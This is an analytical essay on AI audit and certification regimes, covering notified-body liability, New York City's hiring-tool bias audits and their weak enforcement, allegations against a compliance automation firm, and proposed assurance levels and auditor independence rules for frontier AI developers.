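The Court regarded protecting end users as the purpose of the notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether a patient can hold the body directly liable for damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Defective medical devices*). *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU’s New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, also considers what the ruling means for private certification in EU law beyond medical devices. Liability could change a certifier's incentives more than accreditation does, because a certifier that makes a €5,000 profit on a client could face €20 million in claims if 1,000 injured people each claimed €20,000.

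*Schmitt* does not settle what duties notified bodies have under the AI Act. The Act's text goes further than the rules in that case, because it requires notified bodies to run their own tests when the provider's are unsatisfactory. But a notified body will usually judge whether the provider's tests are satisfactory from material the provider has supplied. A provider that showed the assessor one model and sold another would be the AI equivalent of PIP.

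### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, so its experience is more useful than PIP's for judging ordinary AI audits. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Information about the audit must be public and the employer must notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

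*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors calculate "impact ratios" for a tool that selects applicants. The auditor works out the share of applicants the tool advances from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women, then divides each group's share by the highest share. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

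For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but nine of the top ten are men. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, but an employer that interviews the top ten will interview only one woman.

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The auditor reports the figures and nobody decides whether they are good enough, so the audit is closer to testing than to certification.

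### How few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

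The other 95% may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these, so two employers can use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, isn't covered by it or doesn't use such a tool. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

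The posted audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry said in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

Those clients may have made a sensible calculation. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The auditors in these cases may have been honest, but their clients controlled who saw the results.

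### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which counted nine low ratios out of 386. Those 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 each, so the nine low ones could have been spread over most of the reports.

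Some of the audits had no value as evidence. The law allows "test data" where an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so with enough of them any tool would appear fair, even one that rejects every woman. Only 16% of reports used test data of any kind.

Missing information affected many more. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

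s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that none of them advanced, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. In the example above, the women's ratio was 0.8. With 50 more applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be from 40/150 to 90/150. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the women's ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2.

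With limits of this kind, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely all to come from one group. If those people resemble the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

Readers may also have trouble telling whose applicants an audit covers. The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies, seemed to draw on the same analyses. That can be legitimate, but an applicant to Pfizer would not know how the tool treats Pfizer's applicants.

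People still made large claims about the law and its audits. News outlets had said the law would make companies prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

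The critics would expect an auditor never to publish a fail, but the same pattern would appear if clients hid their bad results. Payment also explains only part of the problem. Gerchick and colleagues trace only a small share of the faults to breaches of Local Law 144. Most of the auditors seem to have complied with the law, and an auditor paid by the city would have produced much the same tables under the same rules.

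### What the State Comptroller found

An auditor has less reason to be careful if nobody checks the work. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

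The department relied mainly on complaints, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, the operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department could have looked for violations itself, but rarely did.

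The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems the Comptroller had identified. Nobody has therefore established which of the 17, if any, were false alarms.

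Enforcement may now become tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, as coming from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. More staff would help it find bad audits, but the law would still set no limit on bias and let employers decide whether they are covered.

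### The allegations against Delve

Software that prepares audit evidence automatically could make it much easier for auditors to be lenient. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS Research, March 2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's allegations against Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports on data security. The whistleblower alleged that Delve's platform generated audit conclusions before the audit period had ended, and that the reports marked controls as effective without evidence of basics such as access reviews. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may hold reports that don't reflect their real security.

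Delve denies the whistleblower's claims. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports and is only an automation platform that gathers information and helps customers meet requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the whistleblower calls pre-filled evidence is a set of standard templates.

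These accusations concern data-security reports and are not evidence that anyone has issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without a real audit. But the same kind of software can fill in an AI risk register as easily as a security policy. By Delve's own account, a report's reliability depends on the auditor who signs it, so a buyer should find out who that was and what they examined. An auditor who gets most of its clients through one platform would also have a reason not to reject the evidence the platform prepares.

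### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Part of the problem in all these cases is that "audited" can describe both a glance at some documents and a thorough investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit of a leading AI developer state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the auditors saw more, took less on trust and can be more confident in their conclusion.

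| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of testing through an interface, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, training and test logs, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
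| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; secure hardware records, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

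At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and verify that the model they examined is the one customers use. That check would catch a company that switched models as PIP switched materials, if the switch was crude. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report relied on the company's own document, so it probably belongs near the bottom of this scale.

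Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 feasible and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. The two levels they recommend now can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. They acknowledge this limit, which is to their credit, since several contributors work for organisations that assess AI and would benefit from more demand for audits.

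Stating the level would still help readers a lot, because they could see at once that an AAL-1 audit had not tested the company's honesty. The benefit might not last if companies printed "independently audited" in large letters and the level in small ones. The CV vendor also could not afford the scheme, since one AAL-1 audit would cost more than most small firms spend on compliance in a year.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

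More access doesn't remove the conflict of interest, so Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to limit it. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to look for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

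They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Existing accreditation bodies do something similar for ISO certifiers, but the proposed body's standards would have government authority.

Other American proposals would have a state approve private "independent verification organisations", the bodies for which Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their reporting rules. State approval could keep incompetent firms out of the market. But if a developer can choose among five approved verifiers, all five still compete for its fee, and the most lenient has an advantage. A state could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a levy on developers. Developers would then no longer be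 able to pick a verifier that knows their technology, which is a real drawback while so few people are qualified.

The British government has treated AI assurance as a matter of industrial policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counts about 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market. They contributed roughly £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of the market, and the roadmap discusses ways to support them and improve the quality of their work.

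Growth in the audit market can conflict with audit quality, because the quickest way to sell more audits is to make them cheap and easy to pass. The roadmap's authority is also uncertain, because the government's website now labels it as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, and later governments may not carry out its plans.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The easiest first step would be to publish audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors had used random numbers, and they could find this only because Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary. Nobody can check ISO/IEC 42001 audits this way, because the public sees only a certificate and perhaps a scope. A certifier could publish what it sampled, which faults it found and how the client corrected them, without revealing source code or personal data. To stop clients from hiding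 bad results, it would also have to register each audit publicly before starting it. However, companies may show an auditor less if they know the findings will become public.

Repeat audits would test the certifiers directly. A second body, neither chosen nor paid by the client, would re-examine a random sample of certified companies without seeing the first auditor's conclusions. If 60 repeat audits found no wrongly granted certificates, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad certificates would be about 5%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean test runs. At €15,000 each, the 60 audits would cost €900,000. The New York Comptroller's review was a crude version of this, and it found 17 problems where the original review had found one. That difference is large enough to suggest that repeat audits are worth the money.

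Two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same company because the standard is vague. If both are independent and competent, changing how auditors are paid won't resolve the disagreement, and the standards body has to write clearer requirements.

Buyers and applicants most need to know whether certified systems cause less harm. Edelman's study is a good model because it applied the same outside measure to sites with and without the seal. If 2.5% of one group of AI systems and 5.4% of the other had a serious incident in a year, researchers would need about 700 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ISO/IEC 42001 may not yet have enough certificate holders for a study of that size, although one holder may run many systems.

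Researchers comparing incidents at certified and uncertified companies would have to count them per user or per decision, because big companies are more likely to hold certificates and also have more users. They could also compare companies that narrowly passed with companies that narrowly failed, since these probably differ in little except the certificate, but certifiers would have to share confidential results. If certification improves monitoring, certified companies will find and report more of their own incidents, which would make certification look harmful. Researchers would therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on companies' own reports, such as how certified and uncertified hiring tools treat paired CVs submitted by an outsider.
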